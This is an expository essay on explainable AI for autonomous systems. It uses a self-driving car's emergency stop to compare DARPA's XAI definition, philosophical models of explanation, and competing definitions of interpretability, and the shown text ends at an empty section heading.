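# Explaining, Interpreting and Assuring Autonomous AI Systems

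## What explainable AI is meant to do for users of autonomous systems

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers pursue three aims and often don't distinguish between them. They try to explain why a system did something. They try to interpret its output or behaviour, which by default means making sense of it for some person's purpose. And they try to assure people, which means giving them justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. All three become urgent with autonomous systems, which are machines or programs, such as self-driving cars and drones, that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

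### Learned models and policies

Engineers write conventional software line by line, and when lives depend on it, they check every stage of the work against stated requirements. They build machine learning models by training them on examples instead. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the probability that the image shows a pedestrian. In a neural network, the most common kind of model today, the function consists of many simple units joined by numerical weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running the model on a large set of examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Developers then test the model, for example by counting how many pedestrians it misses, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results.

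A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. One can write it as P(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. The resulting policy may drive a car very well, but it contains no list of reasons for braking.

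A system can work well while nobody can say why it does what it does, because training selects weights for performance and nothing in the procedure forces them to match ideas a person would recognise. Size is part of the difficulty, but McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that people might still fail to interpret a model they could fully inspect, because its features need not be the ones a human would use. In their medical example, two neural networks predicted whether intensive-care patients would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Both were right about 87% of the time on patients who were not in the training data. The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores how much each input contributed to the output. In one network, age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero, and the important inputs were mostly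 those a clinician would consider. Age and gender scored higher in the other. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known about this difference. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding from it that the first network is fairer, since ignoring such features rarely removes bias.

### A car that brakes

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car travelling through a city and preparing to shift into the middle-left lane. A second vehicle suddenly tries to merge from the left, into its path. The car applies emergency braking and stops. It could instead have slowed smoothly, kept its speed, expecting the other driver to yield, or taken some other evasive action.

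There are several ways to explain why an autonomous car braked. One is to cite a purpose, such as avoiding a collision. Montese wants to go further and recover the car's priorities, explaining that it was pursuing both a lane change and safety, and put safety first once another vehicle appeared. An engineer might prefer an explanation based on parts and earlier events, such as an estimate of the other vehicle's path that crossed a threshold.

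To the passenger, the braking might mean that there was real danger and it has passed, that the lane change has been cancelled, or that something is wrong with the car and the passenger should get ready to take over. The car moves the same way in each case, and the passenger might not learn which of these to believe from a correct account of the braking software.

A single stop is weak evidence that the passenger can rely on the car next time. The passenger would need to know how the car behaves across many such encounters, including in rain and at night, and how often it brakes hard for no good reason with traffic close behind. If the car braked because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, a moment before the other vehicle cut in, that explanation would be true and complete, but it would also be a reason against relying on the car. Millions of kilometres of driving can also provide good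 evidence of reliability without any explanation of why the car braked on this occasion.

### From reasoning traces to DARPA's programme

The demand for explanations is older than neural networks. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best documented is MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. According to its builders' history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanations grew out of a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team had the rules translated into English so that doctors could read them, and later replaced RULE with WHY and HOW. When the program asked for information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, and type WHY again to move one step up the chain of goals.

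Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether a patient is a "compromised host". Repeated WHYs reveal that the answer bears on whether the patient is immunosuppressed, which bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids, which bears on what organism is causing the meningitis. This reasoning trace records the steps the program actually took, but it doesn't justify the rules themselves. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) makes the same complaint about rules in general, that they show how a system reaches a decision but not why.

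In a survey of 200 physicians by the MYCIN group, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities in which explaining decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. Yet doctors tended to find the early explanations inadequate. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, two researchers of the time, called this problem the "recap as explanation" myth, the mistaken belief that replaying a program's steps is enough to explain its advice. Later systems tried to fit the explanation to the user's knowledge and goals, and to explain why the program had rejected an alternative.

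Interest then faded along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the years from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter", though some work continued. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, brought the problem back in a harder form. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece, Harborne and colleagues observe that an expert system's symbolic rules at least made a trace easy to produce, whereas the activity of artificial neurons offers no prospect of an intelligible one. Mueller and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the new generation might struggle to reach even the kind of explanation that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

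The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out its plan for an explainable AI programme to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had analysed MYCIN's rules four decades earlier, worked with the twelfth team. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* dates the end of the programme to 2021.

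### The three clauses of DARPA's definition

DARPA defines an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). These are closer to three properties than one, and they call for different evidence, although people usually quote the definition as if it described a single property.

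Explaining a rationale means explaining a particular past decision. For the braking car, this would require evidence about what produced the braking. A "rationale" can be either the process that led to a decision or a good reason for it. The meaning in Gunning's slides is closer to a good reason, because the user receives an explanation that "justifies" the recommendation, decision or action.

Strengths and weaknesses concern a whole range of situations. A table of braking errors by weather and speed would describe them well, and whoever compiled it would not need to know what caused any of the errors. Conveying future behaviour is a matter of prediction, and a passenger who has ridden in the car for a year may predict its braking accurately without knowing anything about its policy. These two clauses belong to assurance, or supply material for it. The questions DARPA imagined a user asking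 divide in the same way. A user who asks "Why did you do that?" or "Why not something else?" wants an explanation. A user who asks "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" or "When can I trust you?" wants grounds for relying on the system. The last question, "How do I correct an error?", is about control.

DARPA had a practical reason to include explanation and prediction in one definition. In one of its two problem areas, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions, reviews explanations of their behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate next. (The other area concerned analysts sifting recommendations from large collections of data.) An explanation is useful to the operator mainly because it helps with the next decision. The programme therefore rested on the hypothesis that people who understand why a system acted will be better at judging when to trust it. DARPA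 planned experiments with users to test this, but combining explanation and prediction in one definition makes it easy to forget that the link between them needs testing.

Messages written for passengers can mix explanation and reassurance within a few words. In the driving system of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model writes to the passenger whenever safety prevents the car from driving as requested. When the car slowed for a traffic light despite a request to go fast, the message cited the light and then added, "Your safety is my top priority!" The mention of the light is an explanation that one could check, but the added sentence is reassurance and gives no evidence that safety is the system's top priority.

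Popular explanation methods do not always give safety engineers the kind of output they need. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) compares what these methods produce with what safety standards for automated driving require. One standard, ISO/PAS 8800, requires engineers to trace the causal chain from a triggering condition, through an error in the AI component, to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, the method that appears most often in research on explaining such vehicles, produces a ranked list of input features, and better software would not change that. The paper found that methods with an explicit causal structure were necessary at three of seven stages of the safety work, including hazard identification and incident investigation, while simpler methods did as well or better at the other four. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends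 on a strict reading of "causal" in the standards, and that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. They also scored only the type of output, so a causal diagram with wrong arrows would still pass. Even so, an accurate feature ranking can answer other questions well and still be the wrong type of output for a safety argument.

### Who asks, and for what purpose

How good an explanation is depends on who receives it. Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who explains the main findings to a patient in plain terms but can take a colleague through the technical steps from test results to diagnosis. McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups who may want explanations of a learned system: people who are affected by its outputs but do not use it, end users, expert users such as clinicians and remote pilots, regulators, the companies that provide the service, accident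 investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers.

They also name six purposes. *Clarity* about the model or its outputs is necessary for the other five. *Compliance* means establishing that a system meets law, regulation or good practice. *Confidence* is a person's assessment of how far to trust an output before acting on it. *Consent and control* covers informed agreement to what a system recommends and the ability to take over from it, as when a car hands control back to the driver. *Challenge* means contesting an output, for instance as unfair. *Continual improvement* means finding and fixing faults. The table shows which purposes they match to each group, along with a question that group might ask about the braking car.

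| Who asks | Purposes | When | A question about the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Does the car brake safely in the traffic it will meet? |
| Service provider | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Before deployment | Did the training data include enough vehicles cutting in? |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After an incident | What did the car detect, and when? |
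| End user (the passenger) | Challenge, consent and control | At the time | Do I need to take over? |
| Expert user (a remote operator) | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | At the time | Should I let the car continue? |
| Person affected (the driver behind) | Challenge | At the time, or later in a legal claim | Was it reasonable to stop dead in front of me? |

Courts may ask much the same questions as investigators, but to decide liability, and insurers may demand evidence that the provider has met the regulator's requirements. McDermid and colleagues based the scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators rather than on a survey, and offer it as a starting point.

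These purposes have different requirements. Compliance and confidence are largely matters of assurance, but challenging a decision often requires justification, which means showing that there were good reasons for it. McDermid and colleagues are firm that XAI methods do not provide this. A method may show that a feature carried great weight in the model, but if the driver behind wants to know whether it was right to give the feature that weight, the people who chose the data and trained the model have to answer.

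### Local and global, inherent and post hoc

Explanations of AI systems are commonly divided into local and global ones. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as why a self-driving car braked at a particular moment. A *global* explanation covers the model as a whole, such as what generally makes the car brake hard. The driver behind the car needs a local explanation, while a regulator deciding whether to approve the car needs a global one. Even many local explanations may not be enough for the regulator, because the cases nobody examined could be the dangerous ones.

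The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. Some models are *inherently understandable*, meaning simple enough for a person to follow directly. A small decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions. Following one path through it gives a local explanation, and reading the whole tree gives a global one. Researchers often call such models "interpretable", though that word has several rival definitions. A *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that is not itself understandable. The widely used LIME method makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model serves as a local explanation, on the assumption that it mimics the complex one near that input. Researchers can also fit a simple model to a complex one's overall behaviour, which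 gives a global post hoc explanation. A post hoc method can run before deployment or while the car is still braking, because "post hoc" does not refer to the time of the event.

DARPA funded both routes, along with attempts to modify deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, partly because it believed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph that they call notional and that plots no measurements. Some researchers hold that only inherently understandable models should make critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues would let the choice depend on the use. They doubt that a driver gains much from a real-time explanation, and think it might be justifiable to give a car a more powerful model and use post hoc methods to analyse incidents. Investigators would then rely on an approximation of the car's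 model, and would need a way to tell how good the approximation was.

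## Explanation: what makes an account of a system's behaviour explanatory

Researchers who build explainable systems often leave the word "explanation" undefined. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behaviour, found a definition of explainability, stated or implied, in only 56 of 105 studies. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the 1940s and still have no agreed theory, but they share some vocabulary. The *explanandum* is whatever needs explaining, such as the car's emergency braking. The *explanans* is what someone offers to explain it. Philosophers disagree about what has to connect the two, and whether anyone has to understand the explanation.

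Engineers can already list the calculations a neural network performs. This list explains everything the network does if an explanation needs only the right connection to what it explains. But if an explanation must also make sense to someone, engineers may be able to explain very little.

### Four models of scientific explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply four well-known models of explanation to a neural network that grades breast density in mammograms. The same models also apply to the braking car.

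Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the *deductive-nomological* model in 1948. On this model, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises. At least one premise must be a law of nature, or something like one, and the argument must fail without it. For the car, one law-like premise is the arithmetic that the network uses to turn a camera image into a score for each possible action. The other is the rule that the car carries out the action with the highest score. These premises and the pixel values at that moment entail that the car brakes. The arithmetic is a law only in a loose sense, since the next software update may change it.

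Hempel later added the *inductive-statistical* model for events that are likely but not certain. Its premises include a statistical law and make the explanandum probable. If the car's policy chooses emergency braking with probability 0.97 whenever a vehicle merges this close, that probability and the merge together explain the braking. Erasmus and colleagues use the model to explain why a network is usually right. In tests, the mammogram network agreed with experts 87% of the time on whether tissue was dense, and one can explain this rate by citing the training procedure and the images. Similarly, a training set with many merging vehicles might explain why the car nearly always stops in time.

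In Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* model, from 1984, explaining an event means showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world. Salmon distinguishes causal processes, which carry a signal or a structure continuously through space and time, from causal interactions, in which processes meet and change each other. An explanation of why a car braked for a merging vehicle would trace how light travels from the vehicle to the camera, the sensor turns it into electrical signals, the signals combine in the layers of the network, and a command reaches the brakes.

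The *new mechanist* model explains a phenomenon by listing the entities and activities that regularly produce it, from a starting condition to an end condition, with no gaps. In a car made of separate components, a detector finds the merging vehicle, a predictor estimates its path, a planner scores the possible actions and a controller applies the brakes. If a single network turns camera images directly into brake commands, the only entities to list may be its nodes and layers. Mechanists stop at whatever level their discipline treats as unproblematic, which for Erasmus and colleagues is the network's architecture. They would go down to the circuits only if the output depended on something at that level, as it would if an overheating chip had caused the braking.

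### Woodward's interventionist account

These models have well-known problems. Suppose the car was travelling at 50 km/h when the other vehicle blocked its lane 20 metres ahead, and that it stopped in 12 metres by decelerating at 8 m/s². One can calculate the speed from the deceleration *a* and the stopping distance *d* with the formula v² = 2ad. This is a valid deduction from a law, but the stopping distance doesn't explain why the car was going at 50 km/h, because the distance depends on the speed.

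Another problem is irrelevance. In a common philosophical example, "hexed" salt dissolves in water, as all salt does. A valid deduction that the salt will dissolve can include the spell as a premise, although the spell has nothing to do with it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that an irrelevant addition makes a deductive explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation.

James Woodward's *interventionist* account handles both problems. On this account, an explanation shows how the explanandum depends on its causes, so that we can tell what would have happened if things had been different. We test for this dependence by intervening, which means changing one factor in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Engineers could rerun the scene in a simulator with the other vehicle merging 60 metres ahead instead of 20. If the car now slows gently, the gap helps to explain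 the emergency stop. If changing the other vehicle's colour makes no difference, the colour is irrelevant. Intervening on the stopping distance would not change how fast the car was going beforehand, so the stopping distance does not explain the speed.

Erasmus and colleagues agree that this account may be useful, but they leave it out of their argument. Woodward wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying" than those the older models provide, and they don't think such preferences should decide whether something is explainable. This reason is weak because whether the braking depends on the gap is a fact about the car, even if some people may find Woodward's explanations more satisfying. Including the account wouldn't weaken their argument, because a network's output depends on its input no matter how many weights it has.

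### The indefeasibility argument

The conclusion Erasmus and colleagues want is that explainability is *indefeasible*, meaning that no amount of added complexity can defeat it. Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation consists of an explanans, an explanandum and a process that connects them, such as deduction or the description of a mechanism.
2. Whether something is an explanation depends only on that connection, and not on whether anyone finds it satisfying or learns from it.
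3. A more complex explanans can have the same connection to the explanandum as a simple one.
4. The outputs of neural networks have explanations under all four models.
5. Therefore these outputs remain explainable, however complex the network becomes.

They defend step 3 for each model of explanation in turn. If the braking follows from laws L and facts E, it also follows from E and a longer list of laws that together entail L. A causal story with more processes is still a causal story, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

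The statistical model is a problem for step 3 because extra facts can lower the probability of the explanandum. Suppose that emergency braking has a probability of 0.97 when a vehicle merges this close, but only 0.3 when the road is also wet. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the fuller account is then a less successful explanation, but still an explanation. That is hard to reconcile with their introduction to the model, where they write that a gene mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it didn't make the cancer more probable. So step 3 doesn't hold for every model as they describe it. The problem is limited, because the deductive model covers a network that simply picks the highest score.

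Understanding requires an explanation plus something in the person, which philosophers variously describe as grasping the explanation or finding it intelligible. A radiologist may fail to understand what an engineer understands, and complexity makes this more likely. Erasmus and colleagues therefore think that people have misdescribed the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability shown in DARPA's notional graph, and that any trade-off would be between accuracy and ease of understanding.

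The argument depends mostly on step 2, which some philosophers reject because they think that an account nobody can understand isn't an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, so failing to understand doesn't show that there is no explanation. This reply doesn't quite work, because their opponents can accept that understanding requires explanation and still hold that explanation requires understanding. Their remark about learning is a better reply. A student can often recite a correct explanation from a textbook before grasping it, and it would be odd to say that the textbook contained no explanation until then.

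### A full printout of the car's computation

The manufacturer could answer the passenger's question with a complete and accurate printout of the computation, listing every pixel value, weight and intermediate result up to the brake command. If the network has ten million weights and each page holds 500 numbers, the weights alone would fill 20,000 pages.

The printout meets the deductive-nomological standard because the brake command follows from the pixels, the weights and the rules of arithmetic. It also records the mechanism node by node. Erasmus and colleagues therefore have to count it as an explanation, and they admit that their view lets in many bad ones. In their terms, the printout needs *interpretation*, which means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. They cite computer-assisted proofs, such as Georges Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem, as explanations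 that can be too long to hold in mind. But the main purpose of a proof is to establish that the theorem is true. Everyone already knew that the car had braked, so deriving that fact is useful only if it helps to show why.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers an even longer answer, which cites the whole model, its training data and its training process, and denies that it is an explanation. For Räz, an explanation must have a basis in fact, and people must be able to grasp it, at least in principle and after suitable training. The second condition doesn't make explanation a matter of individual taste, because in science the community of experts settles what people can grasp. The longer answer fails this condition because no expert could take in 20,000 pages of weights.

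*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with failures in simulated driving, distinguishes two aims an explanation may have: avoiding an outcome and reproducing it. The printout is ideal for reproducing the braking, because the same pixels and weights will give the same command again. But it doesn't identify any change that would have avoided the emergency stop. Because it starts from the trained weights, it also can't show why training produced a car that brakes so readily.

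### Páez's turn from explanation to understanding

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shares with Erasmus and his co-authors the premise that an explanation in the traditional sense must be true. But Páez thinks this requirement makes explanations of opaque models impossible. Nobody can trace the successes and failures of a deep network to particular causal paths through its layers, partly because developers use randomness in training.

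This overstates the problem. Anyone who has the weights and the input can trace every calculation that leads to the brake command, even if training involved randomness. The claim is more plausible for components that a manufacturer buys from a supplier and cannot open. It is also plausible if "causal paths" means paths that a person could make sense of, since nobody can tell from the numbers alone which of them relate to the merging vehicle.

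Páez recommends that the field aim instead for understanding, which can tolerate some falsehood. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but it gets the lines, stations and intersections right, and people find their way with it. Similarly, a passenger might think of the car as braking harder the sooner it expects a collision. The network may contain no such rule, but the passenger could still use the idea to predict the car's behaviour well in ordinary traffic. Such a model should be as faithful to the original as possible, and whoever offers it should be open about where it fails.

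Páez doesn't want to call these aids explanations, because the word would lose any definite meaning if it covered everything that improves understanding. Others are willing to change the definition. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts theories that define an explanation as the correct answer to a question with *pragmatic* theories, which define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. It argues that explainable AI needs a pragmatic theory, because an explanation is of little use if users cannot understand it, but that the theory should not be too subjective.

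### What people ask for when they ask why

The best-known argument for considering an explanation's audience comes from social science. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argued that AI researchers had been relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to the survey, the explanations people give each other are contrastive, selected and social.

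Explanations are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the actual event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, which would also have cooled her down.

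Explanations are selected, in that people pick one or two causes out of many. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. They then completed a sentence beginning "if only", as a member of his family might. Participants who read that he had taken an unusual route home tended to undo the route. Those who read that he had left early on his usual route more often undid the early departure. When participants sympathised with the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but one analysis found more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. The passenger and the driver of the merging vehicle might pick different causes of the same emergency stop, without either being wrong about what happened.

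Explanations are social because one person gives them to another to fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. The psychologist Denis Hilton argues that they should therefore follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. A speaker should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. The printout breaks the last three rules. Miller calls finding the causes of an event *causal attribution*, and maintains that showing someone a causal chain does not necessarily explain anything to them.

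Much of this evidence comes from people judging human actions and everyday events, so it does not by itself show that they want the same from a car. It also concerns what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer explanations that are less likely to be true. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, many participants favoured a single disease as the explanation for a patient's symptoms, even when they were given figures that made a combination of diseases more likely.

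The claim that every explanation is contrastive is probably too strong. Räz points out that one can answer a question that involves no contrast about a simple model's output by describing the whole model. A contrast can also hide what most needs explaining. Someone who asks what they would have to change to get a different decision takes the model for granted, when the better question may be why anyone used that model.

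### Why brake and not slow down gently?

Suppose the passenger asks why the car braked hard instead of slowing down gently. "Because another vehicle cut in" is true, but it doesn't answer the question, since that would also be a reason to slow down gently. It only explains why the car didn't keep its speed. Lipton's *Difference Condition* requires an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

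The size of the gap is a good candidate. The car had 20 metres in which to stop. From 50 km/h, stopping takes about 48 metres with gentle braking at 2 m/s² and about 12 metres with emergency braking at 8 m/s². This explanation is short enough for a passenger to follow, and it distinguishes the two actions by showing that only emergency braking would stop the car within the gap.

The printout doesn't give this answer. Nearly everything in it, including all ten million weights, would have been the same if the car had slowed down gently, and the numbers that made the difference aren't marked. Only the final scores compare the two options directly. Emergency braking might have scored 0.91 and gentle slowing 0.06, but the passenger will then want to know why the scores were so different. A second printout, from a case where the car did slow down gently, would leave the passenger to find the difference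 among millions of numbers.

The answer about stopping distances shows that emergency braking was sensible, but a learned policy may have braked for some other reason. The answer explains the braking only if the braking depended on the gap, which the simulator test with a gap of 60 metres would check. The printout is useful for this test because it contains all the weights that engineers need for the rerun. They would need many reruns, and Páez warns that people who only vary the inputs and watch the outputs have a very weak basis for generalising, and thinks that genuine counterfactual reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works.

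None of this makes explanation subjective. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory of explanation is thoroughly pragmatic only if it depends on context in a way that stating the context can't remove. The foil is easy to state, and once the passenger has said "rather than slow down gently", whether the gap made the difference is a matter of fact. Defenders of the indefeasibility argument can accept this by including the foil in the explanandum, but they would still disagree with Räz and the pragmatists about whether people have to be able to follow an explanation.

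### Three recent definitions

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation of a model *M* as a representation of *M* in some language *L*, for an audience *A* and a purpose *P*. They call a model *explainable* if it has at least one explanation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience understands, and achieves its purpose.

They also require an explanation to contain a hypothesis about what a part of the model does, along with evidence for it. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that part of a medical model produces a U-shaped curve of risk against age, with the lowest risk at 50. If that part computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀ with β₁ above zero, simple calculus proves the hypothesis. Explaining a whole model by their method requires such hypotheses for every part and for how the parts combine, since two risk factors might add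 together or multiply. They present this as one sufficient way to show that a model is explainable, and leave open whether there are others.

This definition excludes much of what the field calls explanation. A ranked list of important features doesn't qualify because it contains no claim about what the model does with them, although it may be evidence for such a claim. The printout doesn't qualify either, even for an engineer who is comfortable with the numbers. Less obviously, the statement "the other vehicle was only 20 metres ahead" doesn't qualify, because it describes the traffic and the definition covers only explanations of models. The explanation would also have to include that the network raises the score for emergency braking as the gap shrinks.

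*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives a broader definition. An explanation is a piece of information that contributes to *R*'s understanding of an explanandum *X*, in a context *C* and with an explainability goal *θ*, where *R* is a representative of a target group, such as a typical passenger. Some of the earlier definitions the paper compares required an explanation to make the person understand. Because this one requires only that the information "contributes", it includes partial explanations, which suits the paper's view of explaining as an exchange that may take several turns.

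The remark about the 20-metre gap now counts as an explanation, and so would a diagram or a simplified model of the kind Páez recommends. The printout is not an explanation for the passenger, who learns nothing from it, but it may be one for an investigator with software to search it. This is fine as long as people say which audience they mean. The bigger difficulty is that the definition covers so much that "explanation" loses its meaning, as Páez warned. An introductory textbook on neural networks would also contribute to the passenger's understanding of the car, but it would be strange to call the book an explanation of why the car braked.

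*Counterfactual* definitions are based on what would have happened otherwise, regardless of the audience. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that names a contrasting event *d*, where the effect *e* would not have occurred if *d* had happened instead of the cause *c*. For the car, *e* is the emergency stop, *c* is the other vehicle merging 20 metres ahead, and *d* could be the same vehicle merging 60 metres ahead. Páez notes that researchers often confuse this with contrastive explanation, which cites a fact, in this case the short gap, rather than describing something that didn't happen.

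This definition excludes the printout, which names no alternative event. But on its own it allows useless answers, since the emergency stop would also not have occurred if the car had stayed in the garage. It can also miss a real cause, as when the car braked for a shadow just before the other vehicle cut in. Without the shadow, the car would still have made an emergency stop for the other vehicle, so the shadow fails the test even though it triggered the braking. One solution is to describe the effect more narrowly, as braking at that exact instant. Another is Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of actual causation, which deals with back-up causes by holding other parts of the situation fixed while testing each cause.

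### Whether a false explanation is still an explanation

Merry and colleagues define both "explanation" and "explainable", but only the second definition requires accuracy. An inaccurate representation of a model can still be an explanation of it, but it can't make the model explainable. Accuracy here means accuracy about the model, not about the world. If a car treats shadows as obstacles, a correct account of how it does so is a good explanation, even though the shadows are not obstacles.

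Leue and colleagues' basic definition doesn't mention truth, though they later propose adding correctness to it. Without that addition, a false statement counts as an explanation whenever it contributes to understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether false statements can do that. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the real cause was faulty wiring, and so doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Strictly speaking, the theory is false, but it would be absurd to deny that the engineer understands the collapse.

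Woodward's test distinguishes the two cases. Keeping vandals away would not have saved the house, so blaming them is a mistake about what the fire depended on. Newtonian physics is very nearly right about which changes would have kept the bridge standing. Telling the passenger that the car braked for the other vehicle, when a shadow triggered the braking, is a mistake like the one about the vandals. Saying that the car brakes hard when the gap is under 25 metres, when the true figure varies between 23 and 27 with the light, is more like the Newtonian approximation. It is accurate enough for the passenger, but not for an engineer who has to set a safe following distance.

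A false explanation can also be useful without providing any understanding. Miller observes that when the goal is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes matter more than the true cause. That is better described as persuasion, and a definition that doesn't distinguish persuasion from explanation is of little use to the passenger.

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that the outputs of explanation methods can support genuine scientific understanding if they are testable. For example, "The car braked hard because the gap was short" implies that the car would have braked more gently with a longer gap, which can be tested. A message that safety is the car's "top priority" cannot be tested unless someone specifies what the car would have done if safety had mattered less.

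## Interpretation: competing definitions and what each implies

"Interpretation" has no history in the philosophy of science comparable to that of "explanation", and researchers use it to mean different, sometimes opposite, things. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) lists how twelve works define "explanation" and "interpretation", and only two of them define both. One work describes interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Another describes explanation in nearly the same way, with "reasons" in place of "cause".

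The definitions are easier to compare on a single example. Suppose engineers run the car's policy through 100,000 simulated traffic scenes, record what it does in each, and fit a short decision tree to the results. The tree asks up to three questions:

1. Is another vehicle in the lane ahead, or moving into it? If not, keep speed.
2. Is it less than 25 metres away? If not, slow down gently.
3. Is the car going faster than 30 km/h? If so, brake hard. If not, slow down gently.

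In new scenes, the tree picks the same action as the policy 96% of the time. For the emergency stop, the answer to all three questions is yes. But the network drives the car, not the tree, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to those questions.

### Interpretability as a property of a model

Other researchers have borrowed Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition treats explaining as one way of being interpretable, so it can't separate explanation from interpretability. Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues observe in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* that Doshi-Velez and Kim use the words interchangeably. The definition is also easy to satisfy. The tree presents the policy in understandable terms, but so might a bar chart or a spoken message, and the "human" could be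 the engineer who built the car or a child riding in it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretable from explainable machine learning more strictly, according to which model makes the decisions. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes her definition of an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is either useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, a designer might allow only models in which a shorter gap never leads to gentler braking. Explainable machine learning instead leaves the black box in place and adds a second model to explain it.

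In this usage, the fitted tree is an explanation. If the manufacturer replaced the network with the tree, the tree would be an interpretable model. A rule requiring interpretability would then restrict which models a manufacturer may put in the car, and adding an explanation to an uninterpretable model would not satisfy it. Ciatto and colleagues, however, discuss the same paper and conclude that Rudin never explicitly defines either word and uses them almost interchangeably.

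Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They use "interpretation attempt" for work that tries to find out how a model operates internally, and "explanation attempt" for work that tries to make its decisions understandable to end users. Explanation attempts often rely on an approximate model like the tree. The paper's glossary departs from this distinction by classing mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components work together to produce its outputs, as an explanation attempt.

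### Opposite names for the same operation

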